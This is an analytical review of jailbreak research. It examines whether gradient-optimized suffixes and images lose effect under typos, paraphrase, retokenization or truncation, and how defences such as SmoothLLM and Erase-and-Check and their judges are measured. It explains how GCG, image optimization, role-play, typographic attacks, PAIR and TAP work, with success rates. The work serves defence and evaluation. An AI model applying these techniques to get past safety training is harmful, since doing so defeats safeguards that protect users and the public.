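# Whether optimized jailbreak inputs are brittle under small changes to the input

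## Optimized and semantic jailbreaks, and what brittleness means

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The models discussed here are large language models, which continue a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and vision-language models, which also accept images. Both learn from huge collections of text that include plenty of dangerous material. Safety training then teaches them to decline certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the model. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) defines a jailbreak as a reworked version of a forbidden request that is more likely to get a useful answer than the plain request.

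Optimized jailbreaks come from a numerical search in which a program repeatedly adjusts characters or pixels and measures the effect on the model until the model complies. Semantic jailbreaks work through their meaning, by persuading or deceiving the model. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) makes nearly the same distinction between "token-level" and "prompt-level" attacks.

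Several defences assume that optimized jailbreaks are brittle, meaning that cropping the image or changing a few characters makes them fail. If this is right, and if semantic jailbreaks survive the same changes, then a model's operator could stop optimized jailbreaks by slightly altering every input, and would know in advance that semantic ones would still get through.

### Inputs found by gradient search

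The best-known search over text is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It needs a model whose internal weights the attacker can read. The harmful request stays as it is, and a string of filler tokens goes after it. The search then tries to raise the probability that the model's reply opens with an agreeable phrase, "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. In symbols, it minimizes the loss

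L = −log p(agreeable opening | request + suffix).

GCG is based on the assumption that a model that starts by agreeing will usually go on to comply. Because text is made of discrete tokens, a suffix cannot be improved through small continuous changes. GCG therefore uses the gradient (the slope of the loss) only as a rough guide to which single-token swaps look promising. It measures the actual loss for a batch of these swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The result is an adversarial suffix, usually a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. The loss does not measure how well the suffix works after a character is deleted, which is a reason to suspect brittleness but does not demonstrate it.

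Zou and colleagues used a separate suffix for each request and got Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, to comply with 99% of harmful requests and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat to comply with 56%. Those figures are now dated. *AnchorRep* (2026), a paper about a defence, reports 77% for direct GCG attacks on a Mistral model but only 5% on Llama-3-8B. Small changes to the input can barely lower a 5% success rate, so a brittleness experiment needs a model on which the attack works.

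Images are easier to optimize than text because pixel values can change by tiny amounts in any direction. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) started with a picture of a panda and repeatedly adjusted its pixels along the gradient, keeping each colour value within a fixed distance of the original. Their tightest limit was 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. They optimized the image to make the model MiniGPT-4 more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, but it also made the model more compliant on subjects those sentences didn't cover. For example, the model complied with requests about violence and crime 50.1% of the time with the original panda and 80.0% of the time with the optimized one. A comparable search over text took about twelve times as much computation and did worse than the best images in every category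 of request.

### Inputs that work through their meaning

The classic semantic jailbreak is role-play. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques, groups it with fictional scenarios that make a request look less risky than it is. In a harmless example, a restaurant's chatbot is told to keep the sauce recipe secret and declines when a customer asks for it. The customer then asks for a scene in which the retiring chef teaches his daughter to make the sauce, ingredient by ingredient, and the chatbot includes the recipe in the dialogue. The scene would still call for the recipe if the customer misspelled "retiring" or changed the daughter to a nephew.

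People write these prompts by hand and share them. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 of them from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts, so a small edit leaves most of the text unchanged.

Typographic jailbreaks put the instruction into an image as readable text. In FigStep, Gong and colleagues turn the request into a heading above an empty numbered list, render both as an image, and add a bland typed message asking the model to fill in the list. A harmless example would be an image that reads "Steps to bake rye bread" above the numbers 1 to 3. The attack needs no gradients or access to the weights, and it succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six open models. Gong and colleagues attribute this to safety training that covered typed requests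 but not visual ones. The gap has not closed. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) encoded requests as picture symbols with a decoding key, and succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent cipher in text.

Two methods don't fit neatly into either family. In PAIR, by Chao and colleagues, one language model writes a candidate prompt, the target model answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacking model reads the whole exchange before trying again. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests on Vicuna-13B with about ten queries per success, while GCG succeeded on 56% with about 256,000 queries per success. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach with TAP, a method that writes several variations at each step and discards the weak ones before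 they reach the target. TAP had a 90% success rate on GPT-4, compared with 60% for the best earlier method.

PAIR and TAP both search by rewriting sentences, which produces fluent prose that a person can read. Chao and colleagues call the output semantic jailbreaks, which seems right. Because these methods combine search with readable text, they can help separate two explanations of brittleness. If brittleness comes from searching hard against one particular model, PAIR and TAP prompts should show some of it. If it comes from unreadability, they should hold up about as well as a handwritten jailbreak story.

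### Attack success rate and mutation

Nearly all the evidence takes the form of an attack success rate, the share of attack inputs that get the model to produce the harmful answer, as scored by a judge. The judge J can be a person, a list of phrases or another model. It gives 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and the rate is the average over n inputs:

ASR = (1/n) Σ J(answer to input i).

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published jailbreak success rates often measure different things. Some count one answer per request, while others count a success if any of several hundred answers was harmful. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. When the team gave Llama 2 7B Chat plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, fifty times each at a very random sampling setting,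 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Comparing a best-of-many rate on the original input with a single-try rate on the altered one will therefore show a steep drop even if the alteration did nothing.

Judges add their own distortion. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "illegal", so pure babble passes. Chao and colleagues checked six judges against human experts on 100 exchanges. The phrase list from the GCG paper wrongly flagged 23% of the failed attacks and missed 16% of the successes. Llama Guard, a model trained to spot unsafe content, wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47%. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

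(share of successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

If those error rates hold and an edit to the input cuts the true success rate from 60% to zero, the measured rate would fall from about 60% to 23% with the phrase list and from about 35% to 7% with Llama Guard. Both measured rates would stay above zero even though the attack had stopped working entirely. The error may also differ between the two families, since Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that unreadable suffixes produce more of the rambling replies that judges mistake for compliance.

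The compliance rate without an optimized image also matters. MiniGPT-4 complied with half the violent requests when given an ordinary image of a panda, so an optimized image has stopped working once the compliance rate falls back to near 50%.

A mutation is a small change that a tester or defender makes to an input. It might be a few random characters or a paraphrase in text, or a crop, a blur or some added noise in an image. An attack is brittle if its success rate falls sharply under mutations that leave ordinary requests understandable. The requirement that requests stay understandable matters because changing every character in a prompt would stop any attack but leave nonsense, as Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) point out in *SMOOTHLLM*. Brittleness also depends on the mutation, so a claim about it needs to specify which one was used. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested optimized images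 on the model Qwen-VL and found low success after JPEG compression or blurring but fairly high success after mild noise.

### Three claims under one word

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, argue for a detector that mutates each input and compares the model's answers. Their case runs together three claims that recur across this literature:

- The attack stops working when somebody mutates it.
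- The model's answers to several mutated copies disagree with one another.
- Ordinary requests keep getting stable answers under the same mutations.

An attack can fail on mutated copies of a prompt without the responses disagreeing. Suppose each copy succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and we record only whether the model complied or refused. Two copies then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p is one half and is about 2% when p is one in a hundred. If a suffix were so fragile that any edit broke it, the model would refuse every mutated copy and the responses would agree. The formula is a simplification, because detectors that compare meaning pick up more than whether the model complied, but a steep drop in success rate still can't substitute for a measurement of response divergence.

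Answers can also disagree when the input is not mutated. Models usually pick their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent models identical prompts repeatedly and found that they flipped between refusing and complying, with a mean flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Showing that mutation causes disagreement therefore requires a control that runs the unchanged input the same number of times. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a similar approach, running each attack repeatedly and measuring its individual success rate.

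Testing whether responses to ordinary requests are stable requires a separate experiment, because a test set made up of attacks contains no ordinary requests. The experiment also needs a definition of "stable", since a slightly garbled arithmetic question may still get the right answer in different words, and a request for a poem will get a new poem every time, with or without a typo. Zhang and colleagues write that mutations hardly affect the answers to benign inputs, but they report their detector's accuracy on those inputs as just "over 80%", which allows for false alarms on nearly one ordinary request in five.

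### A changed input is not a changed model

Papers also call an attack fragile when it works on one model and fails on another. This is failure to transfer, and it happens even though the input is unchanged. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, optimized images against dozens of open models. The images always worked on the models they were optimized against and almost never on any other. Further training of the same model was enough to make them much less effective. The same image scored about 87.5% for harmful helpfulness on one version of a model and about 40% on a later version, where the rate without an attack was about 30%.

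Text suffixes work less consistently across models. Zou and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 on 86.6% of requests, counting a success if any of several suffixes worked, but on only 2.1% from Claude 2. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studied a related problem, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent reads. Suffixes optimized on the small model Qwen3-4B succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on a larger Qwen model, and 1.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

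A jailbreak that fails when its text changes slightly may still work on a different model. Robey and colleagues found that GCG suffixes fail when a small share of their characters change, yet suffixes from the same method transferred from Vicuna to GPT-3.5. Handwritten prompts can show the reverse pattern. Shen and colleagues found that after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of their collected prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time. When they changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, however, the success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.857. Zou and colleagues described the handwritten jailbreaks of the time as "brittle in practice", whereas later work applies the word to optimized ones.

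Sensitivity to input changes and to model changes may still have a common cause. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested the two changes separately on images optimized against LLaVA-v1.5-7B. A pixel change of 0.03 was enough to break the attack, and so was a change of 0.0002 to the model's weights. They conclude that the search ends in a narrow region of low loss, so a small change to either the image or the weights raises the loss. But the 0.03 pixel change was along the gradient, where the loss rises quickly. A crop or a typo isn't chosen to follow that direction, so its effect has to be measured separately.

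## Character edits to adversarial suffixes

The claim that optimized text jailbreaks are brittle began with an experiment on typos. Robey and colleagues used GCG to find 500 suffixes for each of two open models, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The average attack prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix, and the Vicuna prompts were slightly longer. The team then changed a share q of the characters, between 5% and 20%, in one of three ways:

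- **Insert:** pick q% of the characters at random and add a random character after each.
- **Swap:** pick q% of the characters at random and replace each with a random character.
- **Patch:** replace one unbroken run of characters, q% of the total length, with random ones.

Without edits, the suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Nearly every edit setting at least halved those rates, and at q = 10% the rate fell below 1%.

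It isn't clear which edits produced that last figure. Robey and colleagues attribute it to insert and patch edits in their main text, but to swaps in the chart's caption. The caption is probably right, because patches did the least damage to the attack in another of their tests on Vicuna, also at 10%. The attack's success rate in that test was 39.8% under patch edits, 19.1% under inserts and 13.9% under swaps. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, repeats the main text's attribution.

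### A vote over edited copies

Robey and colleagues turned the finding into a defence, SmoothLLM, which works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the incoming prompt and randomly edit q% of the characters in each. The edits cover the whole prompt, because the operator doesn't know whether it contains a suffix, or where.
2. Get the model's answer to every copy.
3. Have a judge J mark each answer 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise.
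4. Take a majority vote, and return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with it.

In symbols, the vote is

V = 1 if (1/N) Σ J(answer to copy j) > 1/2, and V = 0 otherwise.

An attack therefore gets through only if it succeeds on more than half of the copies. This makes the defence much stronger than any single edit. If an attack had a 20% chance of succeeding on each edited copy, independently of the others, it would win the vote across ten copies only 0.6% of the time.

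SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate to below 1% and brought two other optimized attacks close to zero. One was RandomSearch, which tries random changes to a suffix and keeps the ones that help, and the other was AmpleGCG, a model trained on GCG suffixes to generate new ones. These numbers are somewhat flattering because Robey and colleagues tried a range of values for N and q and reported the best combination for each model. But with the settings fixed at ten copies and 5% edits, SmoothLLM still cut GCG's success rate on a different set of requests from 58% to 1% on Vicuna and from 34% to 1% on GPT-3.5.

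They also tried to attack the defence itself. GCG needs a gradient, and the vote doesn't have one. Averaging the gradients over the edited copies doesn't work either, because changing a character can alter how the text splits into tokens, which can give the copies different lengths. So they ran GCG against a stand-in that changes random tokens instead of characters. The resulting suffixes did no better against SmoothLLM than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence that suffixes able to survive character edits are hard to find, because these were optimized against token changes but tested against character changes.

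Brittleness also requires that ordinary requests survive the same edits, but SmoothLLM lowered Llama 2's scores on two question-answering tests. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, the score fell from 76.7% to 64.3% with 5% swaps and 20 copies. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, it fell from 33.8% to 24.8%, about what guessing would give. Patch edits lowered the PIQA score less, to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues call the overall loss modest, but these scores are for 5% edits, half the rate used for the main result.

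Robey and colleagues describe a variant meant to remove this drawback. It raises the voting threshold from 1/2 to (N − 1)/N and returns the answer to the unedited prompt whenever the result of the vote is no jailbreak. As written, this can't work, because an attack that failed on even one copy would count as harmless and the attacker would receive the answer to the original prompt. They report a 0% success rate for GCG on Vicuna with this variant, so presumably their code used a different rule.

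### How often one edited copy still succeeds

After one round of typos on one prompt, the attack succeeds more often than "below 1%" implies. The 13.9% that remained on Vicuna under swaps was measured with SmoothLLM at N = 2. With two copies, "more than half" means both, so the attack succeeded on both copies 13.9% of the time, and on any single copy at least that often. If every suffix were equally likely to survive the swaps, the single-copy rate p would satisfy p² = 0.139, which gives p = 37%.

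According to the paper's appendix, Robey and colleagues made the chart of "perturbed suffixes" by running the full voting algorithm with between two and ten copies. The bars therefore show the combined effect of editing and voting, not the effect of editing alone.

Even then, the figures are not quite consistent. If the copies are independent, a 13.9% success rate with two copies implies roughly 10% or more with ten, yet Robey and colleagues report less than 1% for swaps with more than six copies. That lower figure may hold only at heavier edit rates, or their code may have counted ties as wins for the attacker, contrary to the published rule. In the second case, the single-copy rate on Vicuna would be at least 7%. A 10% swap therefore cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 98% to somewhere between 7% and 37%. The suffixes are still brittle at either rate, but the reported figure of less than 1%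 depends heavily on the vote across copies.

### Success after each changed character

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, took a finer measurement. They wanted to test the assumption behind SmoothLLM's formal guarantee, that a suffix always fails once some number k of its characters have changed. They attacked the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, changed characters in the suffix, and recorded the success rate as the number of changes rose. There was no cliff. The rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero, following the curve

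ASR(k) = a·e^(−bk) + c,

where k is the number of changed characters, b is the speed of the decline and c is the level at which it stops. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted a = 0.2921, b = 0.3756 and c = 0.0133 for swaps, and a = 0.1650, b = 0.1121 and c = 0.0427 for patches. The curves give these success rates:

| Changed characters | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5% | 20.8% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 13.7% |
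| 10 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Level at which the curve flattens | 1.3% | 4.3% |

The part of the success rate that decays halves with about every two swapped characters, but only with about every six patched ones. This agrees with the earlier finding that patches do less damage. (One passage of the paper links the patch parameters to the swap chart, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra state elsewhere that swaps decay faster, which supports the assignment above.)

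The top row is not very reliable. The two curves give different success rates at zero edits, and they can't both be right because the suffix is still unchanged. Both values are also well below the 51% that Robey and colleagues measured for unedited suffixes on Llama 2. The curves are more useful after the first few edits. With ten characters changed, about a tenth of a typical suffix, they give a single edited copy a success rate of 2% for swaps and nearly 10% for patches.

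Kumarappan and Mehrotra explain the shape of the decline by supposing that a suffix depends on a small set of critical characters. If each edit has a chance p of hitting one, the attack survives k edits with probability (1 − p)^k, an exponential decline with b = −ln(1 − p). But their fit for swaps gives p = 31%, so about 30 characters in a 95-character suffix would be critical, which is too many to call a small set.

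Other evidence suggests that most of the suffix matters. *Mask-GCG* (2025) describes a method that removes suffix tokens the attack seems not to need and restores them if the loss rises. On average, it could remove only 4.1% of the tokens from 20-token suffixes, or less than one token per suffix, and 7.5% from 30-token suffixes. If the attack depends on most of its tokens, that would also explain why changing a patch of adjacent characters disrupts it less than changing scattered ones. In a suffix of 20 tokens with about five characters each, ten adjacent changes damage two or three tokens, while ten scattered changes damage about eight.

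The same experiments covered PAIR, in which one language model rewrites a prompt until another complies. In their appendix, Kumarappan and Mehrotra report that PAIR's success declined more slowly than GCG's and flattened at a much higher level. They attribute this to PAIR relying on the prompt's meaning, while GCG relies on an exact string. The difference is in the predicted direction, but its size is hard to judge because they give fitted values only for GCG on Llama 2. PAIR prompts also have no separate suffix, and ten changed characters are a smaller share of a paragraph than of a 95-character string, so a fair comparison would change the same percentage of each.

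In the appendix, Kumarappan and Mehrotra report that Vicuna generally started from a lower success rate than Llama 2. Most other work found the opposite, including Robey and colleagues, who reported 98% for Vicuna and 51% for Llama 2. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that their fitted values depend on the model, the attack and the type of edit, and that all of them come from 7B models.

### Confused replies that count as jailbreaks

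Robey and colleagues counted a GCG attack as successful if the model's reply contained none of the refusal phrases listed in the GCG paper. When they changed 20% of the characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and made no sense. That reply doesn't help an attacker, but it counted as a success because it contained none of the listed phrases. As a result, with four or fewer copies of the prompt, the measured success rate sometimes rose as they changed more characters.

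In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) compared the list's verdicts with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 exchanges and found that the list wrongly flagged 64.2% of the harmless ones. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) puts this error rate at 53.2%, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4 as the judge. The check in the PAIR paper found only 23%, so the rate depends heavily on which replies are tested.

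This kind of error can't explain the fall in success rates, because it makes edited attacks look more successful than they are. If the list marks fewer than 1% of the returned replies as jailbreaks, nearly all the replies contained a refusal phrase. The list can also miss a real jailbreak when a model apologizes and then complies. But it missed only 9.1% of real jailbreaks in JailbreakBench, far too few to explain a drop from 98% to 1%.

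The judge matters more at the two ends of the curve. The starting rates are probably too high. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored the same GCG attacks on a small Qwen model with a phrase list and with GPT-4o, and got success rates of 93.3% and 62.6%. The floors are also doubtful, because Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that the level at which the curve flattens depends on how the jailbreak detector handles each model's replies. A floor of 1.3% could consist entirely of confused answers, so their evidence that success declines gradually is stronger than their evidence that it never reaches zero.

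JailbreakBench also provides a retest of SmoothLLM with a stricter judge, the model Llama-3-70B, on 100 requests. Chao and colleagues used ten copies and 10% swaps, and reused attack prompts made for the undefended models:

| Model | GCG, undefended | GCG, SmoothLLM | RandomSearch, undefended | RandomSearch, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 80% | 4% | 89% | 68% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
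| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 0% | 93% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 4% | 4% | 78% | 56% |

The result for GCG holds wherever the attack worked in the first place. Robey and colleagues also reported that SmoothLLM nearly eliminated the success of RandomSearch, but here RandomSearch kept most of its success on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Part of the reason may be the judge inside the defence, which is separate from the judge that scores the final result. Chao and colleagues used Llama Guard for the vote, and in their own comparison it missed 60.9% of real jailbreaks. SmoothLLM counts a missed jailbreak as a safe answer and may then return it to the user. The judge can't be the full explanation, because GCG's success rate fell to 4% under the same vote. Unlike GCG, RandomSearch also wraps the request in a long handwritten template, which remains readable after a few typos. The template may have been enough for Vicuna and GPT-4,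 while Llama 2 complied only when the suffix was intact. If so, the 68% is weak evidence about whether optimized strings survive editing, because much of the attack was handwritten.

Not every retest of plain GCG finds a success rate near zero. *SlotGCG* (2026), which proposes a stronger attack, tests plain GCG as a baseline and reports success rates of 22% and 24% against SmoothLLM with insert and patch edits. GCG also succeeded most often against those edits in Robey and colleagues' two-copy test, but the *SlotGCG* rates are much higher than Robey and colleagues' paper would suggest.

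Better judges could narrow the disagreement. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on 400 exchanges that included GCG attacks. The most accurate, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successful. The JailbreakBench judging method did worst on Mu's combined measure of missed and false detections, although Mu ran it with a model other than Llama-3-70B. Rescoring the original SmoothLLM replies with a judge like JADES would show how much of the remaining success was real.

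### Suffixes on models of 2025 and 2026

Vicuna and Llama 2 both date from 2023, and GCG often fails on newer models even before anyone edits the suffix. Tan and colleagues ran GCG directly on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, and it succeeded on 4.0% of standard harmful requests and 12.3% of requests for harmful code. They tested about 20,000 candidate suffixes per request, compared with 256,000 at the standard settings, so a full search might succeed more often. But *AnchorRep* reports a 5% success rate on Llama-3-8B from a search at the standard settings.

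Suffixes optimized on one model do even worse on another. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, suffixes optimized on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too low a rate for testing brittleness.

Newer search methods may change this. *SALSA* (2026) describes an attack that trains a generator on known suffixes and samples new ones. The attack succeeded on 100% of requests on Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and a third recent model with 32 billion parameters. Its suffixes would test brittleness much better than GCG's, because they start from a high success rate on models with recent safety training. The closest existing evidence comes from AmpleGCG, which also generates suffixes with a trained model. Its success rate fell to nearly zero under SmoothLLM. If SALSA's suffixes break as easily, the 2023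 finding would extend to recent open models.

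## Paraphrasing, re-splitting and deleting parts of the prompt

Adding a few typos leaves most of a suffix intact, while other defences rework the whole prompt by paraphrasing it, splitting it into different tokens or cutting pieces off the end. GCG suffixes usually fail under these changes too, but the failures are harder to interpret because a paraphraser may drop the gibberish entirely.

### One paraphrase by a second model

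Neel Jain and colleagues ran an early test in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They used GCG to optimize 20-token suffixes on two open models at once, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. ChatGPT then paraphrased each attack prompt, suffix included, in at most 100 tokens, and the target model saw only the paraphrase. Paraphrasing reduced the success rate from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco. Harmful requests with no suffix succeeded 5% and 31% of the time, so paraphrasing removed essentially all of the suffix's effect.

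On a third model, Alpaca-7B, the rate fell only from 96% to 88%. But Alpaca complied with 95% of plain harmful requests, so the attack had added very little for paraphrasing to remove. The rate fell below 95% because ChatGPT sometimes flagged a request as harmful and refused to paraphrase it.

Paraphrasing made answers to ordinary requests worse. On AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality on everyday instructions, scores fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

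An attacker who can read the paraphraser's weights can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser and optimized an input that made it repeat a ten-token adversarial string exactly. They expect this to be much harder when the paraphraser's weights are secret.

### A vote over several rewrites

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps SmoothLLM's majority vote but replaces the typos with rewrites. The target model rewrites each copy of the prompt in one of seven ways: it corrects spelling, puts verbs in the past tense, swaps in synonyms, translates, summarizes, paraphrases or reformats. The defence can use one kind of rewrite throughout or mix them. In the most elaborate version, a small trained network picks the rewrites for each prompt.

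GCG prompts for 50 harmful requests were tested on Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B. The table's last column gives the share of formatting and style constraints that Vicuna satisfied on ordinary instructions.

| Defence | GCG success, Vicuna | GCG success, Llama 2 | Constraints met, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% | 46.8% |
| One paraphrase by a second model | 20% | 10% | 29.8% |
| Vote over past-tense copies | 22% | 6% | 42.0% |
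| Vote over spell-checked copies | 14% | 0% | 42.9% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12% | 0% | 40.7% |
| Vote over summaries | 4% | 0% | 29.1% |
| Vote over rewrites picked by the network | 2% | 0% | 44.2% |

Summaries stopped more attacks than paraphrases but did more damage to ordinary instructions, presumably because a summary drops details such as "use no capital letters". The trained network seems to avoid this trade-off by summarizing suspicious prompts and only lightly correcting normal ones. However, Ji and colleagues trained it on other GCG prompts and on instructions from the same benchmark, so its scores measure how well it handles familiar kinds of input.

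### What happens to the suffix

Jain and colleagues report that ChatGPT usually rewrote the request and ignored the suffix. The target model then received a reworded harmful request without the suffix and refused it. This helps a defender but provides very little evidence about brittleness, because even a suffix that could survive any number of typos would fail if it were deleted.

The result was different when Vicuna-13B did the paraphrasing. Ji and colleagues read 100 GCG prompts that it had paraphrased and found that the suffix had disappeared from only 17. In the other 83, Vicuna had turned the gibberish into a readable instruction. Most often the instruction was to use an unusual output format (25 cases) or to write the answer as computer code (23), and sometimes it was to change the tone, role-play or use another language. One suffix contained fragments of "laughed" and "mathematics",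 and its paraphrase included an instruction to take a humorous approach using mathematical concepts.

These readings had some basis in the original prompts. Ji and colleagues showed people a model's answer to an original GCG prompt and two paraphrases, one of that prompt and one of a prompt that made the same request with a different suffix. People picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ji and colleagues conclude that GCG suffixes use the same strategies as readable jailbreaks.

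That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's own success rates. If the hidden instruction were what made Vicuna comply, the attack should have kept working once the instruction was in plain English, but it succeeded only 12% of the time after a vote over paraphrases. The suffix's meaning evidently affects the content of the answer, but its ability to prevent a refusal seems to depend mostly on the original string.

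A paraphrased attack can fail because the paraphraser dropped the suffix, turned it into an ordinary sentence, or refused the task. None of these is a small change to the suffix. Rewriting the prompt in the past tense comes closer to one. In the example Ji and colleagues print, the rewrite kept most of the suffix's words and mainly added spaces, capitals and a verb. Past-tense copies cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 100% to 22%, but one example isn't enough to tell how often the suffix survived that well. A cleaner experiment would paraphrase only the harmful request and then append the original suffix.

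### The same text in different tokens

Retokenization avoids the problem because it changes no characters. A tokenizer normally starts with single characters and joins common neighbours into tokens according to a fixed list of rules. Jain and colleagues used BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of these joins, so the model receives a longer sequence of shorter tokens. For example, the word "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing".

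The most effective setting skipped 40% of the joins. It cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. Plain harmful requests became slightly more successful under the same treatment, rising from 6% to 11% on Vicuna and from 31% to 33% on Guanaco. Subtracting the plain rate gives the suffix's own contribution, which fell from 73 to 41 percentage points on Vicuna and from 64 to 19 on Guanaco. (A third model, Falcon-7B, complied with plain requests more often than with attacked ones, so it can't tell us anything about the suffix.)

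The exact token sequence therefore matters, since a missing suffix can't explain the drop here. But on Vicuna the suffix kept more than half of its effect, and it should have lost nearly all of it if it worked only as one precise sequence of tokens. Part of the attack must come from the characters or word fragments, which the model can still recognize when the text is split differently. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) supports this explanation, since it found that instruction-tuned models can handle unusual splits of ordinary text.

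Models tolerate unusual splits only up to a point. Skipping 40% of the joins lowered Vicuna's AlpacaEval score from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that this tolerance also varies widely between languages, models and tasks, so results on English prompts may not hold for prompts in other languages.

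Re-splitting a request into different tokens also makes refusals less reliable, even though the text stays the same. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier, on OLMo-2-7B's internal activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe detected every harmful request in normal tokens but only 60% after heavy random re-splitting. When the researchers searched for the most damaging split of each request, the model gave unsafe answers to 40% of the requests.

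Typos have a similar effect. Eight random character substitutions raised the rate of unsafe answers to plain harmful requests from 0% to 19.5%. Rewriting a request can also have this effect. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 19 attacks on 49 models, found that putting a harmful request in the past tense succeeded 13% of the time on average. Semantic smoothing uses the same rewrite as a defence.

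An edit can therefore weaken both the suffix and the refusal, and the measured success rate combines the two effects. Evaluations should compare an edited attack with the plain request under the same edit. If 19.5% of attacks still succeed after eight typos on a model like OLMo-2, the suffix may have no effect. Fine-tuning can reduce the edit's effect on refusal. Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2 to treat re-split prompts like normal ones, and the model then gave unsafe answers to at most 1% of the requests with typos.

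### Deleting the end of the prompt

Erase-and-Check, from Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, removes the suffix deliberately. It relies on a safety filter that labels a text harmful or safe, and it runs before the chat model answers:

1. Run the filter on the full prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains.
3. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
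4. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any version.

Suppose an attacker adds a suffix s of at most d tokens to a harmful request P. One of the shortened versions must then be P itself, so if the filter recognizes P as harmful, the defence rejects the attack. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, this gives

detection rate on P + s ≥ detection rate on P, for every suffix s of length ≤ d.

The guarantee covers suffixes that nobody has invented yet, but its strength depends on the filter. Kumar and colleagues' filter caught 92% of plain harmful requests when they used Llama 2, and all 120 test requests when they used a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a much smaller model. The guarantee also applies only to attacks in a short block at the end of the prompt. Role-play prompts have no such block, and deeper deletions made no difference to them in *Breaking the Assumptions*. Kumar and colleagues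 extend the method to adversarial tokens scattered through the prompt, but the number of versions to check grows very quickly. Covering just six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt with DistilBERT.

The argument would also hold for a suffix that still worked after any number of typos, so a 0% success rate under Erase-and-Check is not evidence that the suffix is sensitive to small changes.

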